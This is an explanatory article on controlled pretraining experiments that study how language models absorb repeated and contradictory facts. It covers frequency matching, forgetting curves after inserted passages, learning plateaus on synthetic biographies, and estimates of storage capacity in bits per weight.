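# How language models absorb repeated and contradictory facts: controlled pretraining experiments

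## What a fact is to a language model and how its learning is measured

A large language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. The trained model can complete "The capital of France is" without looking anything up. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can state from its own stored numbers, without help from the prompt. Some facts appear in the training text many thousands of times and others only once, and the text contradicts itself on many points.

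Controlled pretraining experiments examine how repeated and contradictory facts affect a language model. Researchers invent facts and add them to the training text, so they know how often each fact appeared, in what wording and order, and in how many incompatible versions. They then test which version the model gives and try to explain why.

### Training on the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a word or smaller. In the survey *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) split "This is preposterous!" into six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". A model's vocabulary usually has between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. For any context, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of their probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens added to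 the context.

These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The weights are set during pretraining, the long first stage of training. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text and looks up the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss for that token is −ln p, measured in nats. It is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and takes the next batch. This method is called gradient descent, and a pretraining run usually takes between 100,000 and a million steps.

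Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that minimising this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which means selecting the weights that make the training text as probable as possible. The loss has no term for whether a sentence is true, so a high probability means that a continuation is typical of the training text, whether or not it is correct.

Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Anyone can replay a stretch of pretraining from a checkpoint if they also have the internal state of the training program and the batches in their original order. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general method. They edit some of the documents, replay the stretch, and compare the new checkpoint with the one that training originally produced.

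### Sentences and facts

People usually write a fact as a triple, such as (France, capital city, Paris), but a language model's training text consists of contexts and the tokens that follow them. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) therefore treats a fact as a set of contexts that all lead to one target. For example, "Gracie Tessa Howell's birth year is" and "Gracie Tessa Howell came to this world in the year" belong to the same set because both should lead to 1946. A model that completes one of them correctly may still fail to complete the other.

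Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish knowledge from memorisation. They define knowledge as information about the training data that a model has stored in a form independent of the original wording, whereas memorisation is tied to particular training texts. A model that can reproduce only the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised it, but to know the fact, the model must be able to supply "Paris" however the sentence is worded.

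Experimenters separate the two with probes, which are unfinished sentences that the model has to complete. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) wrote passages about imaginary subjects, such as a government of Mars, and three kinds of probe for each passage. The first kind repeats a training sentence word for word but leaves out its last phrase, "Zorgon's leadership" in one example, for the model to supply. The second rewords the sentence, changing "underwent significant political reform" to "experienced substantial political transformation", but keeps the same ending. The third and hardest kind requires the model to combine several sentences of the passage.

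A model can complete a passage correctly by guessing well. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus, reproduced the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. The model did so about 24% as often for passages outside its training data as for passages inside it. Any claim that a model has learned something therefore needs a baseline for what the model could have predicted without seeing it in training.

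### Why the facts are invented

The same questions arise for real facts, but exposures to them are hard to count. An exposure is one occasion on which the model trains on a text that states the fact. Web text has no index of such statements, so researchers use proxies based on how often the fact's two entities appear together. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counts sentences that contain both entities, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts documents that contain both.

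Such proxies can count passages that don't state a fact and miss passages that do. A page can mention Paris and France without stating that Paris is the capital of France, and a search for "Buffalo Bills" can miss a fact about them in a sentence that only says "the team". To address this problem, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated all of English Wikipedia with the entities each passage mentions, including mentions by pronoun. Measured against these annotations, the precision of ordinary string search fell as low as 27% as it retrieved more passages.

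Contradictions are even harder to count. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and confirmed by hand that 23 of them, or 3.3%, conflict with something else in the encyclopedia. They treat this as a lower bound because nobody can search the rest of Wikipedia exhaustively enough to prove that a fact has no contradiction. Contradictions seem more common on the open web. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) reports a finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions searched on Google return conflicting evidence.

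Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble* that when a model has memorised a sentence from ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether repetition or the sentence's simplicity was responsible. Even a perfect count of the repetitions would not settle this. An experimenter can remove the doubt by assigning the number of repetitions at random.

### A synthetic biography

The most common material for these experiments is the synthetic biography, a generated text about a fictional person. Zucchet and colleagues adapted theirs from earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, which a program draws from fixed lists, including 800 cities for the birthplace, 200 universities, 100 subjects of study and 500 companies. For example, James Frida Zhu comes from Shanghai, studied statistics at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, works for Global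 Dynamics and lives in Cairo.

The program turns this record into text by picking a sentence template for each attribute, filling it in ("James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai") and shuffling the six sentences. Every attribute has 25 templates. The program uses 20 of them in training and reserves five for testing, and the split differs from person to person. A test on Zhu's birthplace therefore uses wording that appears in other people's training biographies but never in Zhu's, so the model cannot succeed by having memorised the sentence. The name and the type of attribute always come before the value, so the preceding text contains everything that a model that has learned the fact would need to predict the value.

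Using invented facts also makes it possible to calculate the loss from guessing. A model that has learned that birthplaces are large cities, but nothing about Zhu, does best by giving each of the 800 possible cities equal probability, for a loss of ln 800, or about 6.7 nats. A lower average loss on held-out sentences shows that the model has learned facts about individual people.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes a set of 2,000 such biographies in which the first 1,000 people each have a second biography that contradicts the original. The experimenters discarded any name that appeared in their model's original training corpus, to avoid unplanned conflicts.

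### Reading the answer

The most sensitive measure is the log probability of the correct answer. If an exposure raises that probability from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, the log probability rises by 2.3, even though the model still answers incorrectly. Chang and Park's team therefore tracked this number after every training step.

Exact-match accuracy is a cruder measure but closer to what a user sees. Zucchet and colleagues count an attribute as correct only if the model predicts all of its tokens. Liu and colleagues note that scoring only the first token can mislead, because "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" both begin with the token "Ant". Christoph and colleagues instead give the model a list of candidate answers and check which one it assigns the highest probability.

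When a model writes freely, a decoding method chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable next token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, often after an adjustment that favours likelier tokens. Greedy decoding discards much of the information in the probabilities because, in Cooper and colleagues' formal description, it gives one continuation probability 1 and every other 0. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds that greedy decoding therefore systematically under-counts the training text that a model can reproduce.

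### What the loss favours when texts disagree

Suppose that ten training texts give the birthplace of the same invented person, in wording that differs only in the city. Seven give Lyon and three give Turin. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to Lyon and 1 − p the probability it assigns to Turin; anything left over for a third city would only add to the loss. The average loss on the name of the city is

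L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of the loss, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero when 0.7(1 − p) = 0.3p, which gives p = 0.7. The loss there is about 0.61 nats, and further training on these texts cannot lower it. An even split would give a loss of 0.69. Near-certainty about Lyon (p = 0.99) would give 1.39, because each of the three Turin texts would then have a loss of 4.6. The training objective thus penalises a model for settling firmly on the majority version. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves more generally that, in each context, the distribution with the lowest loss matches the observed frequencies.

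This result, frequency matching, is the baseline for every experiment on contradictory facts. It does not depend on which version is true, so the best value of p is still 0.7 even if the person was really born in Turin.

What a user sees also depends on the decoding. Plain sampling gives Turin three times in ten. Greedy decoding gives Lyon every time, and would do so even if the texts were split 51 to 49. Sampling at a "temperature" of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, gives Lyon about 84 times in a hundred. A model that always answers with the majority version may therefore only be matching frequencies. The choice of test can also mislead. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows that when the errors take many forms, frequency matching alone yields a high pair accuracy but not a high correct share.

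The derivation assumes well-mixed data. *Neural Bayesian Network Understudy* (2022) reaches the same result for a pair of yes-or-no variables and stresses that it holds only if training runs uniformly over the examples. Order matters because gradient descent works through the texts batch by batch. If the Turin texts all come at the end, the last updates all favour Turin, and by then the model has partly forgotten the earlier texts.

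The calculation also assumes enough capacity, because it sets p for one person independently of everyone else, whereas a real network has to fit all its facts into the same weights. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* analyses an idealised learner that can hold only a fixed amount of information. When all facts are equally frequent, its loss falls linearly as capacity grows, until everything fits. A learner with less capacity than that has to leave something out, which could plausibly be the exact proportions of conflicting claims.

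The final assumption is that nothing in the text distinguishes the versions. The proof in *LLM Biases* applies to each context separately. If every Lyon text opens with the name of one newspaper and every Turin text with the name of another, a model reaches the lowest loss by predicting Lyon after the first name and Turin after the second, each with near-certainty. Wording can have the same effect. If the Lyon texts all use "was born in" and the Turin texts all use "is a native of", a model can fit both perfectly, and its answer will depend on how the probe is phrased. Most experiments on contradictory facts deliberately break one of these assumptions and measure how far the model then departs from 0.7.

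### Kinds of evidence

Some experimenters add invented facts to the training data of a partly trained model. Chang and colleagues resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an earlier release of the open model mentioned above, from saved checkpoints and occasionally replaced part of a batch with their own passages. This method trains a model of realistic size, up to seven billion weights, on the facts alongside real text, though usually only briefly. Wei and colleagues planned their insertions before pretraining began and placed randomly chosen texts between 0 and 256 times in the corpora of models with up to eight billion weights.

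Training a model from scratch gives the experimenter more control, since they can write every sentence it trains on and repeat the run under other conditions. But it limits how large the model can be. The standard model of Zucchet and colleagues has 44 million weights, not counting its token tables, and trains only on biographies, so its results may not carry over to a commercial system.

Researchers can also measure what a model knows by inspecting its internal state. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares a model's output probabilities with a scoring method that reads its internal state, measuring how well each ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Across three models, the internal method found more knowledge, with an average relative gap of 40%. Output tests can therefore miss information that the weights hold. However, finding information in the internal state does not show that the model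 uses it when it answers.

Researchers who study released models can examine real facts at full scale. They compare a model's answers, sometimes at hundreds of checkpoints, with estimates of how often its training text stated each fact. These estimates have all the counting problems described above, and a correlation with frequency alone cannot rule out the effects of other properties that frequent facts share. Nadkarni and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They edit real documents in the original training data to test directly whether a suspected cause has any effect.

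## Adding invented facts to a partly trained model

Pretraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so many experimenters begin from a saved checkpoint. In 2024 Chang and colleagues did this with OLMo and measured, step by step, what happens to a fact after the model trains on it. Later teams have reused the passages from that study and retested some of its conclusions over much longer training periods.

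### The design

Chang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write passages about entities that do not exist, using shorter Wikipedia-style descriptions of real entities as templates. They kept 120 passages and made fifteen probes for each, or 1,800 in total. Of the fifteen, five keep the training wording (memorisation), five reword it (paraphrase) and five combine several sentences (composition).

The model trained on 40 of the passages ten times in the same words, on another 40 ten times in different words, and on the last 40 once. Repeated exposures came 100 steps apart. The rest of the training text was OLMo's ordinary data in its original order, and training continued on that data alone for about 1,500 steps after the last exposure. Each batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, and a passage replaced only part of one sequence.

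The team ran this experiment on OLMo models with one billion and seven billion weights (1B and 7B), starting from checkpoints saved after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that uses each batch's gradient to update the weights. OLMo's optimiser keeps a running average of recent gradients, so a passage keeps influencing the weights for some steps after its batch. Restoring that average lets training resume almost as if it had never stopped.

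### What one exposure adds

Because of the running average, the log probability of a fact peaks slightly after the exposure. Chang and colleagues took the highest value within 50 steps, by which time the passage's weight in the average has fallen to 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. They call the size of the rise effectivity:

E(q, i) = ℓ(q; peak i) − ℓ(q; before i)

ℓ(q; ·) is the log probability of the correct ending of probe q at a given moment, "before i" is the moment just before the i-th exposure, and "peak i" is the moment after that exposure when the log probability is highest.

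On average, the log probability rose immediately after each exposure, then fell until the next one. The first exposure produced the largest rise, and later ones produced roughly equal rises. Gains were largest on memorisation probes and smallest on composition probes. Varying the wording between exposures almost eliminated the gap between memorisation and paraphrase probes, but identical copies produced larger immediate gains on all three kinds of probe.

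The 7B model gained more from each exposure to a fact than the 1B model, even when the team trained both at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. The checkpoint taken after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining gained no more than the one taken after 170 billion. OLMo's learning rate falls by almost two thirds between those checkpoints, which could have hidden a benefit from more pretraining, so the team repeated the test at one constant rate and again found no benefit. They suggest that models trained on more text can recall more facts mainly because their training data contains more facts and repeats them more often.

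*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) is more pessimistic. It hypothesizes that a model activates fewer of its internal "memory vectors" as pretraining proceeds, so new knowledge keeps overwriting the same ones. Its experiments continued training checkpoints on text from a new domain, which changes the data much more than adding a few passages to an ordinary batch. This difference in design may explain the disagreement. Neither result suggests that long pretraining helps a model absorb a new fact more quickly.

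### How the gain fades

To follow the decline, Chang and colleagues define retainability as the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

R(q, t) = [ℓ(q; last peak + t) − ℓ(q; start)] / [ℓ(q; last peak) − ℓ(q; start)]

"Start" is the moment before the first exposure. R is 1 at the last peak and reaches 0 when the log probability is back where it began. Plotted against the logarithm of time, the average R falls along a nearly straight line. The steepness of that line is the decay constant a:

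R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂ / t₁)

For memorisation in the 7B model at 500 billion tokens, the decay constant a was 0.25 after verbatim repetition and 0.21 after paraphrased repetition. This constant is the share of the original gain that the model loses with each tenfold increase in time. The formula does not specify the base of the logarithm, but the appendix implies that it is 10. The appendix lists the point at which each fitted line reaches zero, in units of "log(Tokens)", and the verbatim value is 11.02. In base 10 that means 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. As a natural logarithm it would mean about 61,000 tokens, far less than a single batch, although the gain visibly lasted for more than a thousand steps.

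If ten verbatim exposures raise the probability of an answer from 1% to 10%, then on the fitted line it falls to 6.4% after 15 steps (R = 0.81), 3.6% after 150 (R = 0.56) and 2.0% after 1,500 (R = 0.31). Most of the loss comes early, and the remaining gain fades more and more slowly.

Chang and colleagues call this a power-law relationship, but the curve they fitted is logarithmic. In a power law, R would be proportional to t raised to a negative power, which gives a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. This matters because a logarithmic decline reaches zero at a definite time, which a power-law decline never does.

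They also conclude that models forget duplicated text faster than paraphrased text. Their decay constants for memorisation support this in the 7B model at the normal batch size, but less clearly elsewhere:

| Model and checkpoint | Identical copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 170 billion tokens | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 7B, 500 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 7B, 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.20 | 0.18 |
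| 1B, about 500 billion tokens | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1B, 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 7B, 500 billion tokens, batch of 128 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The last 7B checkpoint forgot more slowly because its learning rate was lower. The difference disappeared when the team trained all three checkpoints at the same learning rate.

By step 2000, about 1,100 steps after the last exposure, the identical copies had lost most of their lead over the paraphrases. Faster forgetting explains only part of this, because the fitted lines suggest that the model still retained about 34% of its gain from identical copies and 36% of its gain from paraphrases. Much of the gap narrowed because both gains shrank to about a third of their original size, which reduced the difference between them.

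### The learnability threshold

If a model loses everything it gained from seeing a fact before the fact appears again, each exposure starts from nothing and no amount of further training will help. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between exposures that still lets these gains accumulate. They estimate it from the point where the fitted line reaches zero. With a threshold of 105 billion tokens, a model would learn a fact from a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens only if the fact occurred more than about 14 times, evenly spaced. This could explain why language models do badly on obscure facts even after very long training.

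The team measured only the first 1,500 or so of those 25,000 steps. The rest is extrapolation, which depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the gain followed a true power law that matched the fitted line at 15 and 1,500 steps, about 17% of it would remain at 25,000 steps, and rare exposures could add up. Chang and colleagues caution that the real threshold may differ from their estimate and probably varies with the number of related facts in the corpus.

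*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect a gradual transition. In its simplest model, each pattern's strength shrinks by a fraction d at every step and moves part of the way towards its full value whenever the pattern appears. If r is the average reinforcement per step, these rules imply that the strength settles on average at r/(r + d) of its full value. A pattern with r equal to d settles at half strength, and one that appears a tenth as often settles at about 9%. In this model, rarer patterns end up weaker, but there is no threshold frequency below which they disappear entirely.

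### Smaller batches

Chang and colleagues also resumed training with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048. Each exposure produced a larger gain, presumably because the passage made up sixteen times as much of its batch. The gain also faded sooner. For verbatim memorisation in the 7B model at 500 billion tokens, the fitted line reached zero after about 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. They conclude that small batches reduce the set of facts a model can learn.

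The interval shrinks by a factor of 37 when measured in tokens. But a batch of 128 sequences contains a sixteenth as much text as the larger batch, so the model makes sixteen times as many weight updates for the same number of tokens. The interval falls only a little over twofold when measured in updates, from about 25,000 to about 11,000. Tokens are the more useful unit for a developer with a fixed corpus, because they determine how long the model goes between two mentions of a fact. The much smaller drop in updates is the relevant one for judging how much each update erases. The comparison is also imperfect, because the team reset the optimiser's state for the small-batch runs and tested only these two batch sizes.

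### More copies and different moments

The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues allow a test of spacing over whole pretraining runs. The team inserted the same texts, the same number of times, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly all tasks, the models trained on the larger corpus had memorised the texts less well. Retention therefore depends on both the number of exposures and the amount of other text between them, as expected if facts fade between exposures.

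A biography also leaves a stronger trace in a model when the training data contains more copies of it. Wei and colleagues measured how often a model gives a lower loss to a biography it trained on than to a comparable one it didn't, where guessing would score 50%. For the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, the figure was 54% after one copy, 65% after four, 90% after 16 and 100% after 64. The 1B model scored lower, with 56% after four copies, 70% after 16 and 93% after 64.

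Four copies in 500 billion tokens is one per 125 billion, a longer interval than the threshold estimated for OLMo's 7B model, but the 8B model still shows a clear trace of the text. This is evidence against a strict cut-off, but it isn't decisive, because the copies fell at random points, so some came close to the end of training, and because recognising a biography's text is easier than supplying a fact from it. In a separate run, the team gave the models a differently worded version of each biography at each exposure. The resulting 8B model was less accurate than the original at choosing a missing attribute when the prompt contained the rest of the biography (89% against 100%). When the prompt gave only the person's name, it was more accurate than the original if there had been many copies.

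Wei and colleagues trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens each and confined the insertions to one part of the run. When the insertions all fell in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorisation of the texts. When they all fell in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model with insertions spread over the whole run. At intermediate checkpoints, memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended and then declined. This agrees with the earlier estimates from Chang and colleagues, whose fitted lines for the later 1B checkpoints after verbatim repetition reach zero between 40 and 60 billion tokens. In Wei and colleagues' run, 75 billion tokens of other text followed the early insertions.

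Models may retain traces of heavily repeated material for longer. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained a 1.5-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments running at once. In one experiment, they inserted test questions with their correct answers early in training, varying the number of copies. After roughly 150 billion further tokens, the model had forgotten much of this material. The effects of 4 and 144 copies were still statistically significant, but those of the numbers in between were not. Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute this pattern to differences between the groups of questions, so small remaining effects in this experiment are weak evidence of retention.

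Even spacing may not be the best use of a limited number of exposures. *When to Review* (2026) applies flashcard-style scheduling to continued pretraining, repeating each piece of old material at intervals that depend on how well the model still predicts it. On Wikipedia material, models trained this way answered 49.0% of questions about old knowledge correctly, compared with 27.4% when training always repeated the material the model currently predicted worst.

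### A control run for the forgetting curve

After an insertion, the log probability of a text may rise partly because the model has become better at predicting similar texts. Chang and colleagues inserted all 120 of their passages and held none out for comparison, so some of the gain they measured could come from the model learning a style that the GPT-4 passages share.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, made a much stricter comparison. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before it was turned into an assistant, replacing about 0.2% of the text segments with their own documents. The control was the original run, whose data was otherwise identical. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents with similar length, source and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert.

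One exposure raised an unseen document's log probability by an average of 0.022 nats per token more than its partner's, and the inserted document came out ahead in 85% of pairs. The concern about similar texts proved justified. Scientific papers that the model never trained on also rose, by 0.042 nats per token, because most of the inserted text consisted of such papers. That is more than the 0.023 nats that came from inserting a particular paper. Repetition then had an almost exactly proportional effect:

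| Exposures | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (nats per token) | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.328 | 0.726 |

Banaei and colleagues also tracked each document across the checkpoints. The model retained 68% of a document's peak gain after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures are upper bounds, because the first checkpoint came on average 495 updates after the exposure and missed the true peak.

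They can also be used to check the earlier extrapolation. Chang and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to verbatim memorisation in their latest 1B checkpoint. Rescaling it to begin at the same delay and converting updates to tokens gives predictions of about 73%, 43% and 18%. The curve thus describes the fading reasonably well out to around 30 billion tokens, almost five times as far as the original measurements. This is only approximate evidence, because the two experiments used different learning rates and kinds of text.

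Testing only the finished model would have missed all of this, because documents from early and late in the run ended with nearly the same gain, about 0.018 nats. The learning rate fell steadily to zero, so early documents produced a high peak gain (0.084 nats) but kept only 21% of it, while late documents produced a lower peak (0.022 nats) and kept 82%. This balance depends on the learning-rate schedule, which explains how timing can seem irrelevant in one experiment and decisive in another.

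### From log probability to an answer

Chang and colleagues did not test whether their models could state the invented facts in freely generated text. Bordt and Pawelczyk took four of the same passages and had another model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 steps, a program increased the number of insertions if the average probability of the correct answers was below a rising target, and reduced it if the average was above. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about the passages correctly. This used 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per passage, which is 0.003% of the training text. Fewer tokens might be enough, because the insertion rate varied throughout and the paraphrases may have been less informative than natural text. Still, the result suggests that ten exposures, which clearly raise log probability, are far too few for a model of this size to answer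 reliably.

The two measures can also diverge after a model has learned a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models trained on single facts and then on ten later ones. Some could no longer answer any question about the first fact, although they still assigned its original statement a higher probability than before training. Training on the later facts through varied examples instead of one repeated sentence raised retention of the first fact by 38 percentage points, while the same change to the first fact's own training made no clear difference.

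More repetition can reduce how much a model recalls. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes continued pretraining of a small LLaMA model on the same documents for 100 passes, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The model's predictions of the text kept improving before levelling off, but its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Across the models in that work, how often an entity had appeared in the original pretraining was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned new facts about it, and the models never learned new facts about some rare entities.

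### Facts without a rival

No text in OLMo's corpus contradicts the passage about the fortieth government of Mars. The forgetting curves therefore describe how a fact fades while the model trains on unrelated text. They cannot show whether a model trained on conflicting versions of a fact matches their frequencies, follows the majority or prefers one source. Training on a contradictory text would also raise the probability of a different answer to the same question, leaving less for the original answer because probabilities must sum to one.

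The curves suggest that if two versions of a fact have equally many exposures, the more recent one should start with an advantage. On the fitted line for identical copies, a version last seen 15 steps ago keeps 81% of its gain, and one last seen 1,500 steps ago keeps 31%. The curves don't show how much a later version also overwrites an earlier one. Measuring that requires training a model on both.

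## Training from scratch with common and rare facts

The OLMo checkpoints had already trained on at least 170 billion tokens when they first saw the invented passages, and a single exposure was then enough to raise the log probability of a fact. Untrained models respond very differently. Zucchet and colleagues trained models from random weights on synthetic biographies alone and controlled how often each person appeared. Their experiments show how the ability to recall facts develops, and why the same number of exposures can teach a model a lot or nothing.

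### A long plateau

The standard 44-million-weight model has eight layers (successive stages of computation). It trains for 16,000 steps on batches of 128 biographies. When 64,000 people appear equally often, each appears about 32 times, each time in a newly generated text.

The loss on the attributes falls quickly at first, as the model learns which cities, companies and dates occur and how often. It then plateaus for a long stretch of training at about 6.8 nats, averaged across the six attributes, which is the loss from guessing based on these overall statistics. Accuracy stays close to zero during the plateau. The loss falls again as the model links people to their attributes.

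This plateau lengthens almost in proportion to the number of people, across populations from 4,000 to 256,000. Each person has therefore appeared roughly the same number of times when the plateau ends, whatever the population size. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations. The weights may be near a point where the loss surface is almost flat, which slows gradient descent. Or the model may need several biographies of the same person before there is enough evidence to link a birthplace to that person. The near-proportional growth favours the second explanation. The same pattern appeared at other learning rates and batch sizes, and in models with up to 400 million weights.

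### What develops during the plateau

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that move information between positions in a text using a mechanism called attention. At each token, the network computes how much information to take from each earlier token, and these proportions form the attention pattern.

Earlier research suggests that transformers recall a fact about a person in several steps. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then retrieve what their weights store about that name. A later attention layer carries the requested attribute to the position where the model has to predict it. Until this connection between name and prediction exists, an error on "Shanghai" has no clear route back to "James Frida Zhu", and training adjusts weights that have more to do with irrelevant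 words. Zucchet and colleagues proposed that the plateau is the time this connection takes to form.

Researchers tested the role of attention by transplanting attention patterns from one model to another. They trained a reference model, saved checkpoints, and then trained a second model from the same initial weights. At every layer, the second model used the attention pattern that a reference checkpoint produced for the same text, but it still had to learn everything else. Patterns from later checkpoints made it learn faster, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints within the reference model's learning plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau.

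Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage, the model attends mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "is a native of", which help it guess a city but not the right one. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it changes one component and measures the effect. But attention may not be necessary for the plateau, since a recurrent network, which passes information along the text in a different way, also went through one. The more general cause may be that the network does not yet have a way to connect a name to its attributes.

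This could explain why Chang and colleagues saw no such delay in OLMo, which had presumably formed its recall circuits long before their earliest checkpoint. It is also a reason to expect very early exposures to have little effect. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a finished model does not retain data from before the plateau ended.

### The benefit and cost of unequal frequencies

Some real people appear in text more often than others. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues ranked the invented people and drew the person at rank i with a probability proportional to i^−α. When α is 0, everyone is equally likely to appear. When α is 1, the person at rank 100 appears a hundredth as often as the person at rank 1.

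The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. The most common people appear often enough for the model to form its recall circuits early, and it can then use the same circuits for everyone else. Raising α further, which makes the distribution more unequal, lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model began to overfit to a handful of people.

The cost falls on everyone further down the ranking. The expected numbers of exposures in a standard run with 64,000 people are roughly as follows:

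| Rank of person | Equal frequencies | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 22,900 |
| 100 | 32 | 910 |
| 32,000 | 32 | 16 |
| 64,000 | 32 | 10 |

About four in five people appear less often than they would under equal frequencies. After the plateau, progress depends mostly on these rarer people, so equal frequencies work better. The best compromise depends on the share of training time the plateau would otherwise take up. The best distribution is more unequal when the population is larger or the training run is shorter.

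Another run varied how often people appeared in a single model's training data. Of the 128,000 people, 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest, with about 89 exposures each compared with 11. The model correctly predicted the attributes of the 8,000 but reached only about 50% accuracy on the rest.

Changing the mix of people during training can avoid much of the compromise. Zucchet and colleagues trained on a subset of people first, which shortened the plateau, and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, the final model predicted 94.9% of attributes correctly. To check whether the benefit came only from concentrating on fewer people, they also trained a model on 83,000 people throughout. It predicted 97.7% of those people's attributes correctly, equivalent to 63.3% of the attributes for all 128,000, so the switch to training on everyone mattered. Each result comes from a single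 run, with the best settings from a small search.

### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. The best way to handle an unfamiliar name is to predict from the overall statistics, and the model did this during the plateau. Soon afterwards, as it began to learn about the people in its training data, its loss on the unfamiliar people rose above the guessing level because it gave high probabilities to wrong cities and employers.

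On average, the model was still less confident about people it had not seen in training than about people it had, so its confidence is some evidence of what it learned. But a confident answer does not prove that the model saw a text stating it. In experiments with conflicting versions of a fact, a model that answers "Turin" may have learned nothing about the person. The same overconfidence makes it harder to train the model on new people later, and that training also damages what the model had already learned.

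### How many facts fit

A model could fail to learn a rare fact because the fact appeared too few times in training or because the model had no capacity left. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity by training models with between one million and 500 million weights on biographies of up to 20 million people. They used the loss on names and attributes to calculate how many bits of information each model had stored, where one bit distinguishes two equally likely values.

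After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored up to about two bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was about one bit per weight.

Their biographies show what this means in practice. A person's record consists of one of two genders, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. Multiplying these gives about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible records, and log₂ of that number is 47.6 bits. The model also has to learn which names exist. If one million people have names from a pool of 160 million, this adds log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits per person. The whole population then requires

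1,000,000 × (47.6 + 7.3) ≈ 55 million bits.

At two bits per weight, a model needs about 27 million weights to store the facts about everyone. If it sees each fact only 100 times in training, it needs about 55 million.

In the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the model performed worse on rare people because they appeared too seldom in training, not because it lacked space. By the same arithmetic, the 64,000 standard biographies, including the names, contain about 4.6 million bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of the model's weights.

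How often a fact appears in training also affects comparisons between model designs. Allen-Zhu and Li found little difference in capacity between an updated GPT-2 design and the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs when models saw each fact 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, the GPT-2 design stored about 1.3 times as much as the newer ones. They traced the gap to the newer designs' feed-forward layers, which take longer to train.

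*How much can language models memorize?* estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, which is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. It measures all the information a model holds about a dataset when there is nothing to generalise from, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts inside sentences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of two to four bits per weight.

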